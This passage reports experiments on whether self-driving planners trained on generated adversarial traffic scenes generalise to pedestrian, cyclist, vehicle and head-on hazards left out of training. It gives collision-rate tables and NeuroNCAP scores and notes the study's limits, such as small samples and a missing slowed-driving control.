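Ma and colleagues also tested whether a planner improves on a kind of hazard missing from its generated scenes. They removed all the examples with pedestrians, retrained LatentDriver, and tested it on hidden pedestrians. They then did the same for cyclists and vehicles. The last two columns show how far the collision rate fell, in percentage points, compared with training on recordings alone.

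| Kind left out | Tests | Reduction with all kinds in training | Reduction with this kind left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 216 | 56 | 52 |
| Cyclists | 213 | 56 | 54 |
| Vehicles | 55 | 45 | 24 |

Some of the improvement clearly carries over, but a pedestrian and a cyclist emerging from behind the same van are similar hazards, and the vehicle result comes from only 55 tests. The researchers also did not repeat the slowed-driving control for these versions, so we don't know how much of the carried-over improvement comes from lower speed.

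Training on generated attacks may also help a planner handle dangers that those attacks rarely include. The attacks that the search found against DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins and almost never head-on, but after training on them its score in NeuroNCAP's head-on tests rose from 3.2 to 3.9 out of 5. After training on the scripted scenes, which included oncoming vehicles, it reached only 3.3. SparseDrive scored slightly higher in the head-on tests after training on the scripted scenes (4.1) than after training on the attacks found against it (4.0).

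The hazard in all of these trials was another road user in the car's path. None tested whether a planner trained on cut-ins or hidden pedestrians would also do better with debris, floodwater or a closed lane.
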